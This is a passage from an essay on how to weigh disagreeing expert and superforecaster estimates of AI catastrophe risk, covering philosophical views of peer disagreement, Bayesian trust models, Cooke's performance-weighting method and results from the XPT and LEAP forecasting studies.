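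Anna breaks Independence by using her own view about vaccines to judge someone who disputes it. This doesn't seem dogmatic, because the evidence on vaccines is so strong. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, argues that whether we should compromise depends on how resilient our beliefs are, or roughly how well they would hold up against new evidence. For example, suppose two people are each 50% confident that a coin will land heads, one because they have flipped it 10,000 times and got heads half the time, and the other only because they know nothing about it. Ten heads in a row should hardly change the first person's confidence, but the second should start to suspect that the coin is biased.

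Estimates of AI risk are much less resilient than beliefs about vaccines. In the adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic and the median concerned participant each said that a single development could change their estimate at least threefold. An aggregator whose estimate could change that much has less justification than Anna for rating people as less reliable when they disagree with it.

### Lord's case against Independence

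In *From Independence to Conciliationism*, Lord (2013) argues that Independence is false. Suppose you have just moved into an apartment, and the last tenant, Adams, never redirected her mail. Priscilla, who sorts mail at the post office, believes that Adams still lives there. You know she is wrong because only you and your roommate live there. Independence requires you to ignore that reasoning when you assess Priscilla's belief, and Lord thinks this requirement is absurd.

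A defender of Independence can reply that you have a separate reason to discount Priscilla's opinion, which is that you have more evidence than she does. Lord imagines a referee enforcing the rule who lets you say that you have more evidence but blows a whistle as soon as you say what it is. Lord finds this combination bizarre and concludes that if you can cite the fact that you have more evidence, you can cite the evidence too.

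An aggregator could be in your position if an expert gave an estimate before an important result came out. But well-informed skeptics and concerned researchers have mostly seen the same evidence, so the dispute about AI calls for a narrower principle. Lord considers and rejects one that applies only to people who share your evidence, because a professor grading an exam can surely use the assigned passage to show that a student misread it. Lord accepts that a still narrower principle, which applies only to epistemic peers, has no uncontroversial counterexamples.

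Lord's best example is a roommate, Mark, who signed the same lease as you and has seen the same rooms but thinks Adams lives there. Lord says your evidence about who lives there is enough to dismiss Mark's opinion, without checking whether he is drunk. That seems right, but few of us have better evidence about anything than about who lives in our own home. Lord's examples show that an opinion can count against the person who holds it when the evidence is overwhelming or when only one side has seen it, but neither is true of AI catastrophe.

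### Kelly's argument that the evidence still counts

Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* gives an argument that doesn't depend on near-certainty. Suppose two equally able people study the same evidence for a claim, and the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One concludes 20%, but the other misreads the evidence and concludes 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly objects that the evidence then has no effect on the answer, since two people with those opinions would end up at 50% whatever the evidence supported.

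The problem is worse if both misread the evidence. If it supports 30% and they conclude 70% and 90%, they will compromise at 80%. The equal weight view then seems to make 80% a reasonable belief, although neither had good grounds for anything near it before they met.

Kelly treats opinions as one kind of evidence among others. Litmus paper turning red is a sign of acid because the two reliably go together, and a good forecaster's prediction of rain is a sign of rain for the same reason. It would be odd if opinions always canceled the other evidence. Kelly therefore proposes weighing people's opinions together with the evidence that led to them, and calls this the Total Evidence View. Opinions can still matter a great deal. A mathematician with a sound proof should become less confident if one colleague after another, each consulted separately, says it is mistaken.

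The Total Evidence View sometimes lets us downgrade people because of their answers. Kelly describes a seminar in which a classmate seems as sensible as you at the first meeting, but then spends the term defending flimsy arguments and answering objections badly. You may reasonably stop regarding the classmate as a peer. Kelly says Elga's horse-race argument doesn't rule this out, because it works against people who favor themselves by a fixed percentage in every disagreement, and the Total Evidence View sets no fixed percentage. You are right to downgrade the classmate if the answers really were bad, but not if you were too dogmatic to see their merits. Kelly admits that the two cases may feel the same to you.

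Christensen replies that the equal weight view only describes how to respond to one piece of evidence, a peer's disagreement, so someone can follow it and still end up with an unjustified belief because they misread the other evidence. But he largely agrees with Kelly about third parties. If a third person correctly reads the evidence as supporting 20%, and then learns that one peer said 20% and another said 80%, Christensen thinks this person should end up below 50%. Kelly thinks 50% is reasonable for a third party who has only the two opinions to go on.

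An aggregator is a third party, so on this point the two philosophers are closer than their theories suggest. Both would let an aggregator who can interpret the evidence on AI risk use it, but it is hard to know whether one can. *Anticipating Failure and Avoiding It* argues that we can expect trying to use the disputed evidence to make us less accurate. Kelly would answer that evidence can justify a belief even if it fails to persuade a reasonable opponent. That may be true of an aggregator's private opinion, but someone who publishes an average for both sides has to defend the weights to people who interpret the evidence differently. Kelly agrees that telling them one's own interpretation is correct would be pointless.

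### Yudkowsky on picking a side

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for many years, argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that we can't avoid judging the substance. The book is about when people should think they can do better than recognized authorities. One of its examples is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy Yudkowsky thought was far too tight. He had sided with critics such as the economist Scott Sumner, which required following the arguments well enough to pick a side and noticing that the bank's governors had little to gain personally from getting the policy right.

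"Trust the experts" wouldn't have settled the matter, because it doesn't specify whether the experts were the central bankers or their critics. Even trusting mathematicians over numerologists requires believing that mathematics discovers truths and numerology doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks we should reason about other minds much as we reason about everything else, by predicting people's accuracy from how they think and correcting the prediction as results come in.

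This is a good description of how sensible people choose whom to believe, but for AI catastrophe we won't get the results. Yudkowsky also warns that a sloppy thinker can always find a reason to dismiss physicists as part of a broken academic system. Even existing results can be hard to interpret neutrally. In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, which takes the opposing view, one reader says that Yudkowsky's circle has a very strong track record and that this is evidence against modesty, though the essay uses it as evidence for modesty.

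### How belief and trust change together

A probability model shows what happens when an aggregator judges sources' reliability by their opinions and has nothing to check those opinions against. Suppose the risk from AI is either high or low, and each source has a 0.5 chance of being reliable. A reliable source says "high" with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low. An unreliable source says "high" with probability 0.5 in either case. The sources' errors are independent. The aggregator hears one source say "high" and another say "low."

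The aggregator doesn't know which kind of source is speaking, so the chance of each report is an average over the two kinds:

P("high" if the risk is high) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

P("high" if the risk is low) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3

Hearing "high" therefore multiplies the odds of high risk by 7/3, and hearing "low" multiplies them by 3/7. An aggregator who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, rises to about 21% after hearing "high" and returns to 10% after then hearing "low".

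Trust in the sources does change. If the risk is high, the probability that the alarming source is reliable, given that it said "high," is (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.7, or about 0.643. If the risk is low, it is (0.5 × 0.1) / 0.3, or about 0.167. The aggregator still thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, so trust in the alarming source is now

0.1 × 0.643 + 0.9 × 0.167 ≈ 0.21.

For the reassuring source, the two conditional figures swap places, which gives

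0.1 × 0.167 + 0.9 × 0.643 ≈ 0.60.

An aggregator who starts at 90% gets the mirror image:

| Starting credence in high risk | Final credence | Trust in alarming source | Trust in reassuring source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.21 |

These aggregators all heard the same reports, made the same assumptions about the sources and applied the rules of probability correctly. The first can truthfully say that the more trustworthy source thinks the risk is low, and the third can say the opposite. But neither has learned anything about the risk, because the difference in trust came entirely from their starting opinions.

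An aggregator misleads readers by publishing the result as expert opinion. Suppose the first and third aggregators used their trust figures as weights on the XPT's extinction medians, 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. The first would report about 1.1% and the third about 2.3%. Readers would reasonably assume that each aggregator had learned something about the experts.

The model also explains why Anna is right about her acquaintance. If she is 99.9% sure that vaccines don't cause autism, her trust in a source who says they do should fall from 0.5 to about 0.17. Her conclusion, too, comes from her prior opinion, but that opinion rests on good evidence that other people can check.

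### What breaks the deadlock

The aggregators could learn how reliable the sources are by testing them on other questions with known answers. Suppose a long series of these questions showed that the alarming source was reliable and the reassuring one was guessing. The guesser's report would then be worthless, and the reliable source's report would multiply the odds of high risk by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The aggregator who started at 10% would go to 50%, and the one who started at 90% would go to about 99%. They would still disagree, but both would have moved in the same direction because of evidence that didn't depend on their own opinions about AI. This assumes that a source who is reliable on the other questions is also reliable on this one.

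More sources would also help, because enough reports with independent errors can overcome even a strong starting opinion. Suppose 12 of 20 sources say "high" and 8 say "low." The eight "low" reports cancel eight of the "high" ones, and the remaining four multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The aggregator who started at 10% ends up at 77%, and now trusts each alarming source more than each reassuring one (0.53 against 0.28).

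Experts' errors are rarely independent, though. Kelly discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that nearly all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Presumably each group learned its view from its teachers. If all 12 alarming sources had copied one teacher, and all 8 reassuring ones another, the aggregator would have only two independent reports and would be back at 10%.

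### Counting the same report twice

Using a report to revise trust in its source, and then using the revised trust to reinterpret the report, counts the same report twice. An aggregator at 10% may reason that the alarming source now looks unreliable, so its warning deserves less weight than it got the first time. But the lower trust already reflects that warning. If the aggregator reruns the calculation with the revised trust levels of 0.21 and 0.60, the credence falls from 10% to about 5.3%. Revising trust and rerunning the calculation again lowers it to about 1.7%. The aggregator who started at 90% goes to about 98% in the same way, although neither aggregator has received any new reports.

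Aggregators can easily make a version of this error even when the reports are new. Merdes and colleagues compare the two best-known models of source reliability. In the first, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either always right or answers at random. Let h be the aggregator's credence in high risk, r the aggregator's trust in the source, and a the chance that a source answering at random says "high." After one report of "high,"

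new credence = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

new trust = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a).

With h at 0.1 and the others at 0.5, credence rises to 25% while trust falls to 17%. In the second model, by Erik Olsson, a source can be anything from always right to always wrong. If average trust falls below one-half, a warning from that source counts as evidence that there is no danger.

Researchers who use Bovens and Hartmann's model have considered all of a source's reports together. Those who use Olsson's have taken them one at a time, carrying the new credence and the new trust forward as if they were unrelated. Merdes and colleagues show that this gives reports the wrong weight and makes the answer depend on their order. Suppose that, in Olsson's model, trust initially averages two-thirds, and one source produces five separate studies that all have the result "high." An aggregator who starts at 10%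 and handles them one at a time goes to 18%, 21%, 19%, 14% and finally 8%, ending up less worried than before the five warnings. Someone who starts at 90% becomes practically certain.

The correct method is to consider all five reports together, starting from the original level of trust. In this example, five matching reports multiply the odds by six, which raises the first aggregator's estimate from 10% to 40%. The step-by-step method goes wrong because it treats the risk and the source's reliability as independent. Trust fell only because the aggregator thought the risk was probably low, so if the risk is high, the source is probably a good one.

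Olsson and others have used models of this kind to simulate how groups polarize as their members lose trust in people who disagree with them. Merdes and colleagues think such results cast doubt on whether it is rational to revise trust this way. The drawback of the correct method is that the revised trust figures it produces have no further effect on what the aggregator should believe about the question, because the initial trust has already determined how much all the reports count.

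Merdes and colleagues also tested how much revising trust helps. In their simulations, each agent heard ten reports from one source, and each combination of settings was run a thousand times. Some agents revised their trust after each report, using either Olsson's model or a step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's that the researchers built for the comparison. These agents were hardly more accurate than agents whose trust stayed fixed. When a source was consistently wrong, agents who began with moderate trust in it and no opinion on the question did not detect this. The researchers conclude that neither model solves the problem of judging a source that has no track record.

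### The same scientist with a different conclusion

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that a message affects people's trust in its source, as well as the other way around. In an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, participants initially lowered their trust in a source that supported an unlikely claim, as Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts.

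The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman published in 2011. They asked a representative sample of 1,500 American adults to imagine that a friend wanted to know whether a book's author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. According to *Why 'scientific consensus' fails to persuade* (2010), the author had a doctorate from one major university, taught at another and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. The books were about climate change, nuclear waste and gun control. For each book, the researchers randomly varied whether the author described the risk as high or low and kept the credentials the same.

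The researchers had also measured the participants' cultural outlook. Some were hierarchical and individualistic, favoring traditional authority and self-reliance. Others were egalitarian and communitarian, favoring equality and shared responsibility. When the author described climate change as an established risk, the first group was over 70 percentage points less likely than the second to call the author an expert. When the author described the evidence as unsettled, the second group was over 50 points less likely than the first to call the author an expert.

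These results are consistent with participants reasoning well from what they already believed, because the probability model produces the same pattern. If two aggregators both begin with trust of 0.5 in a source, one report of "high" lowers that trust to 0.26 for an aggregator who started at 10% and raises it to 0.62 for one who started at 90%. If a participant had good evidence about the climate, some of the difference in trust was justified.

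But the participants' judgments followed their cultural outlook, and a person's liking for hierarchy isn't evidence about the climate. Both groups used the same method and got opposite lists of experts. Egalitarians who trusted the scientist warning about climate change were closer to the scientific consensus, but not because of the method, which would have confirmed whatever they believed at the start.

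Judging experts this way also distorts people's idea of what most experts think. In another part of the study, according to The Journalist's Resource, 78% of egalitarian communitarians thought most expert scientists agreed that global warming was happening, while 81% of hierarchical individualists thought scientists were divided or mostly disagreed. Someone who counts a scientist as an expert mainly when the scientist agrees with them will find that most experts agree with them.

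A professional aggregator knows far more about AI than most of these participants knew about the climate, and may be less prone to the same error. An organization that rates experts could easily check this by giving its raters descriptions of a researcher that are identical except for the researcher's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, which would be 0.1% in half of them and 20% in the rest. If the ratings differed, the raters would be using the estimate to judge the researcher, and the organization could ask them what evidence about AI risk justified doing so.

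## Selecting experts by their accuracy on settled questions

Scoring people on questions with known answers looks like a neutral test. Skeptics and concerned researchers can agree, without settling anything about AI, that a forecaster who was 90% sure of a hundred answers but got only 60 right was overconfident. An aggregator could ask everyone the same seed questions, score the answers, and use the scores to weight each person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe.

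The best-known method of this kind is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. Organizations have used it to combine experts' judgments about volcanoes, dams and nuclear accidents. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) sets out the model's principles. The data must be open to checking, experts must face an empirical test, the scoring must give them no reason to misstate their opinions, and nobody may prejudge the experts. The parties commit to the method before they know its result, and anyone who then rejects the result must show that the method broke some requirement of good science.

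### How the classical model sets weights

Experts answer seed questions about quantities in their own field. For each quantity, they give three figures, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. For example, an expert who gives $2, $4 and $9 for a price thinks there is a 5% chance that the true price is below $2, a 50% chance that it is below $4, and a 95% chance that it is below $9. The three figures create four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to many seed questions should fall into the four ranges in about those proportions.

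To measure how far an expert is from this ideal, write N for the number of seeds, s for the share of true answers that fell in a given range, and p for the share expected there. The test statistic is

2N × the sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s / p).

The sum is the divergence between the observed and expected shares, and it is zero when they match exactly. The calibration score is a p-value, which here means the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by bad luck. It comes from a standard statistical table, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are the results for two experts who each answer ten seeds:

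| | Answers in each range | Divergence | 2N × divergence | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident expert | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.751 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The careful expert has the best possible score on ten seed questions. A perfect match is impossible because it would require half an answer in each outer range. The overconfident expert's ranges should have contained nine of the ten true answers but contained only four.

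The model scores informativeness as well as calibration, because an expert can avoid overconfidence by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Informativeness is higher when an expert's probability is more concentrated. If the possible answers run from 0 to 100, an expert who gives quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 scores about 0.23 for informativeness, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration times their informativeness, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets zero weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the weighted combination the highest score on the seed questions, scoring it as if it were one more expert.

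If the careful expert gave the wide ranges and the overconfident one the narrow ranges, the products would be about 0.187 and 0.002. Even without a cut-off, the careful expert would get 99% of the weight. Using weights this unequal is close to choosing one side's forecast. On the XPT's extinction question, giving superforecasters 99% of the weight and AI experts 1% would produce an average of about 0.4%. Swapping the weights would raise it to nearly 3%.

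### How well performance weights work

Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 panels that had used the method. The performance-weighted combination scored higher than both an equal-weight average and the best single expert in 27 of them. In another 15, it gave all the weight to one expert. The equal-weight average scored highest in only one panel.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two problems that weaken these results. The comparison used Cooke's own measure, which may have favored Cooke's method automatically, and it tested the weights on the same seed questions that had set them. Later researchers dealt with the second problem by setting the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scoring the combined judgments on the rest. Performance weights still beat equal weights in 26 of 33 newer studies, which would happen only about once in a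 thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) measured how close the median of each combined distribution came to the true value. Compared with averaging the experts' own medians, performance weighting improved these predictions by 43%, and combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights improved them by 29%. So about two-thirds of the gain came from combining whole distributions instead of single numbers, which doesn't require choosing between experts.

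The weights are also noisy. Because the calibration score is a p-value, a perfectly calibrated expert is roughly as likely to get 0.2 as 0.8. If two perfectly calibrated and equally informative experts answer separate sets of seeds, there is about a 50% chance that one will get at least twice the other's weight, and about a 25% chance that one will get at least four times as much. Adding seeds makes it easier to spot badly calibrated experts, but the weights of well-calibrated experts will still vary by chance. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that ten seeds are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

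Seeds provide even less information when their answers share a cause. If a recession surprises everyone, experts who forecast growth in ten countries may get all ten wrong because of one mistake. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated this problem and found that the usual score could reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three real studies, sets of 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In Calleo's model, no number of seeds can provide more information than about 15 independent ones if the surprises on every pair of seeds have a correlation of at least 0.25, or about seven if the correlation is at least 0.5.

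The pace of AI progress affects almost every question about what AI will soon be able to do. A single guess about that pace in 2022 would have made someone either wrong about most benchmarks or seemingly an expert on all of them.

Performance weighting still seems to be a modest improvement on equal weights for volcanoes or dams. But Cooke and Goossens say that to use it, someone has to judge that performance on the seed questions is relevant to the question of interest. They report that scores on almanac questions, which test general knowledge, don't predict how well experts do in their own fields. In most of their studies, the seeds closely resembled the real questions. One panel, for example, forecast official office rents in Dutch cities as seeds and the rents of a company's own buildings as the real questions. Even on that panel, one portfolio manager got all the weight, and for eight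 of the 16 seeds, leaving out that seed alone changed the combined forecast about as much as the experts differed from one another.

If an analyst can't find relevant seed questions, Cooke and Goossens recommend giving up on this kind of consensus. The analyst can instead survey the range of expert opinion or give equal weight to people representing different interests.

### The first resolved questions from the XPT

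The XPT provides the most direct evidence on whether seeds can help with AI risk, because the same people answered both short-run and long-run questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the answers, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

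Larger differences in skill did show up in the scores. A sample of educated members of the public did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant, about the gap between a middling student and one in the bottom 3% of the class. So an aggregator could use these questions to justify trusting XPT participants over the public, but not one XPT group over the other.

On these questions, combining forecasts mattered much more for accuracy than choosing the right kind of forecaster. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups.

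Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the institute, the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Scoring experts on settled questions can reward them for ignoring real dangers. Suppose ten independent disasters each have a 2% chance of happening by next year. One forecaster correctly says 2% for each, and another says 0%. There is an 82% chance that none of the ten will happen, in which case the second forecaster scores better. A standard scoring rule would favor the first forecaster on average over many such tests, but an aggregator usually has only one.

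If forecasters were weighted only by their accuracy on the resolved questions, the no-change algorithm would get as much weight as a typical superforecaster. But it would put the chance of human extinction at zero, whatever was happening in AI. The trend algorithm wouldn't give a clear answer about AI risk, because its answer depends on which trend is extended. The trend in AI capabilities leads to machines far more able than people, while the trend in world population doesn't point to extinction. Anyone combining forecasts has to choose which trend matters, and this is part of what skeptics and concerned researchers disagree about.

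### What a correlation near zero can show

Short-run accuracy in the XPT had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so neither skeptics nor concerned researchers can cite the resolved questions to show that the best forecasters agree with them about AI risk.

The data don't rule out a modest relationship. Even with all 169 participants, chance could easily hide a true correlation of about 0.15 in either direction. Accuracy on 38 questions is also an imperfect measure of skill, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If people's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with their forecasting skill, a correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would show up as 0.15.

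A relationship this small could still affect an average. Under Meng's formula, a correlation of 0.15 between weights and estimates would move the average by 0.75 percentage points if the weights had a standard deviation equal to their mean and the estimates had a standard deviation of five percentage points. That is a large shift when the average is only 1% or 2%.

The null result also doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. Suppose the true risk is 2% and the best forecasters all estimate between 1% and 4%, while half of the worst estimate 0.01% and the other half around 4%. The correlation between accuracy and estimates could then be close to zero even though the best forecasters were much nearer the truth. An aggregator could check whether accurate forecasters' estimates are closer together than those of inaccurate ones. But accurate forecasters could also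 agree because they share a mistake, and nobody could rule that out without knowing the true risk.

### How the choice of seeds brings back the circle

The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions overall, but each did better on some subjects. The table below gives the average probability each group assigned to the outcome that occurred for the AI questions, and each group's median forecast for the climate questions.

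| Question | Actual figure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark (competition problems) | – | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU benchmark (exams in many subjects) | – | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark (reading comprehension) | – | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | – | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $7.50/kg | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg |
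| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 Mt | 0.32 Mt | 0.60 Mt |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI and overestimated green technology. The experts were less wrong about AI, and the superforecasters were less wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture.

A concerned researcher will say that only the four AI questions are relevant. The experts' average probability on those questions was 24.6%, and the superforecasters' was 9.7%. Weighting the groups in proportion to these averages gives the experts 72% of the influence and an XPT average for extinction of about 2.3%. A skeptic can reply that the climate questions are a better guide to how specialists think about dramatic change in their own field. Weighting the groups in inverse proportion to their errors on hydrogen and carbon capture gives the superforecasters 61% of the influence and an average of about 1.4%.

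Both aggregators could truthfully say that they weighted people by accuracy, but both rules are crude, and each side can fairly object to the other's. The experts on hydrogen were presumably not the experts on AI, so their optimism is weak evidence about AI researchers. The four AI questions all depended on how fast AI would improve, so they may provide little more evidence than one question would.

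To decide between the two sets of seeds, an aggregator needs a theory of what drives AI risk. Someone who thinks the main uncertainty is how soon AI will surpass people should choose questions about benchmarks. Someone who thinks the main uncertainty is whether society will respond to warnings might choose questions about how governments handled past dangers. Someone who thinks the main obstacle to extinction is the difficulty of killing everyone might choose questions about wars and pandemics, on which people who expect little to happen have usually scored well. Skeptics and concerned researchers disagree about which of these matters most, so they will also disagree about which seeds to use.

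The questions that are easiest to score may be the least useful for telling the two sides apart. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about the risks from AI. If two people make the same forecasts on every settled question, they will get the same score, however much they disagree about catastrophe.

Predicting what AI will be able to do is also a different skill from predicting whether it will cause a catastrophe. Suppose a superforecaster puts the chance of extinction at 0.38% partly because they think there is only a 50% chance of very advanced AI this century. If they became certain such AI was coming, their estimate would double to 0.76%, still far below the AI experts' 3%. The rest of the gap would come from beliefs about what advanced AI would do and how people would respond, and benchmark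 scores are poor evidence about either. A concerned researcher could reasonably answer that faster progress also makes advanced AI more dangerous, because it leaves less time to make it safe. A superforecaster who accepted this would more than double their estimate, but they couldn't work out from benchmarks how much higher to go.

Cooke's idea of committing to a method in advance offers a partial solution. Skeptics and concerned researchers could choose the seeds together before anyone answered them, so that neither side could pick seeds after seeing who had done well. But each side would probably reject seeds on which it expected to do badly. Both sides might make similar forecasts on the remaining seeds, so those seeds would do little to determine the weights.

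### A mathematics problem as a test of forecasters

Some AI questions divide people sharply. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys several hundred experts, asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance. A quarter of the experts gave it less than 30%, and another quarter more than 81%.

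In November 2026, a year after the results came out, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. The proof was found with Claude, Anthropic's AI, and Alpöge released it in a form that computers can check line by line. Rubinstein ran four separate checks, which found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

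The event the experts were asked to forecast has therefore happened, but the question may not formally resolve for some time. Under LEAP's terms, the Clay institute must credibly report either that AI has found a solution or that people have found one and testify that AI helped them substantially. A majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and probably impossible to produce without the AI. If there is no credible report by the deadline, the question resolves "No."

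On 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance." But the institute also said that reaching the required human understanding would be arduous, and it defended its unhurried way of evaluating solutions. This could count as a credible report that a solution exists, though a stricter reader could wait for the institute to accept the proof. The prize will take longer, because a solution must first appear in a refereed journal or similar outlet and then survive at least two years of scrutiny, as Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains. LEAP's terms don't require a prize, but the institute might not endorse the proof much before it awards one.

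The delay could matter because LEAP asked the same question with deadlines at the end of 2027 and 2030. On the strict reading, the 2027 version could resolve "No" even though the proof appeared 13 months before the deadline. Experts who doubted that AI could do this so soon would then get good scores for the wrong reason. The Clay Mathematics Institute may have a second case to consider by then. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) reported in September that another of the seven problems, about the motion of fluids, had apparently been settled. That could also count toward LEAP's question if AI's contribution was large enough.

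LEAP scores answers to questions like the 2040 one by squaring the difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. If that question resolves "Yes," an expert who said 81% would get about 0.04, the median expert would get 0.16, and an expert who said 30% would get 0.49. Despite the large gaps in scores, this result would be only modest evidence against the expert who said 30%, because events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. An aggregator who had considered the 81% and 30% forecasters equally credible should now favor the first by only 2.7 to 1.

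The date of the proof was more surprising than AI's help with it. In late 2025, a small group of forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had a median date of September 2031 for the next solution to any Millennium problem. Their median for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, about 33 years too late.

LEAP also provides a small test of whether forecasting skill carries over to questions about AI, because some members of the public on its panel already had accuracy scores from other studies. On the Millennium question, the more accurate of these people tended to expect less from AI. The relationship was weak (no correlation on any LEAP question was above 0.27), but selecting people for past accuracy would have moved the average slightly in the wrong direction. One question can't show that accuracy records mislead people about AI in general, but it does show that a good record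 can come from expecting little change, a habit that can fail when change speeds up.

Scoring the Millennium question now would create a bias in the opposite direction. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve "Yes" as soon as it happens, but it can resolve "No" only after 2040 ends. If an aggregator scores only the long-range questions that have already resolved, all of them will have resolved "Yes", and the experts who expected the fastest change will seem most accurate. To avoid this, the aggregator can fix a date in advance and score everyone on what had happened by then.

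### What the 2030 questions could add

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute can then check whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight, and whether the best forecasters over the longer period have unusual views about existential risk. If the people who did best by 2025 do no better than anyone else by 2030, there will be little reason to expect their skill to extend to 2100. If they do better again, the case for weighting forecasts by past performance will be stronger, but anyone who does this will still have to assume that the skill lasts another seven decades and applies to an unprecedented event.

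Some questions won't distinguish the groups. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so they will be about equally right or wrong. Other questions could distinguish them, but only if something unlikely happens. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about superintelligent machines, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "Yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a "No" would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

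Participants in the adversarial collaboration forecast whether testers will conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down, a question closer to the danger itself. The median forecasts were 1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned participants, so a "Yes" would favor the concerned participants by 25 to 1, and a "No" would favor the skeptics by about 1.3 to 1. Four independent questions like this that all resolved "No" would favor the skeptics by about 3 to 1, so even years without alarming results could provide some evidence. But a concerned researcher who expects such abilities in 2035 instead of 2030 could get all four wrong and still be right about the danger.

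## Selecting experts by tests that need no known answer

An aggregator who needs weights now can't wait until 2030 for more seed questions to resolve. Some researchers therefore score forecasters without using outcomes. They check whether a person's probabilities are consistent with one another, whether the person can predict other forecasters' answers, or whether the person understands the opposing view. These scores are available within days, even for questions about 2100.

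### Probabilities that fit together

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI will surpass humans at nearly all intellectual work this century at 80%, the chance of catastrophe if it does at 10%, and the overall chance of catastrophe at 2%. The first two figures imply an overall chance of at least 8%, so this person has made a mistake somewhere, and we can tell without knowing anything about AI.

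We can't tell which estimate is wrong, though. Raising the overall figure to 8% would fix the inconsistency, but so would lowering the 10% to 2.5% or the 80% to 20%. Coherent estimates can also be completely wrong. Someone who gives human extinction this century a 100% chance and survival 0% is coherent, and so is someone who gives the reverse.

Still, coherent people tend to forecast better. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents a questionnaire that tests coherence separately from any forecasting. In a study described in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), 75 people forecast 11 events and took an 18-question version of the questionnaire, and their coherence and accuracy correlated at 0.50. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that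 most earlier studies found only weak links between coherence and accuracy, but that weighting people by coherence has made combined forecasts over 30% more accurate than a simple average.

Mellers and colleagues used breast cancer screening as one of their problems. In it, 1% of 40-year-old women who go for routine screening have the disease. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. A woman with a positive result has only about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, because far more women are healthy than sick. Skeptics and concerned researchers can agree on that answer.

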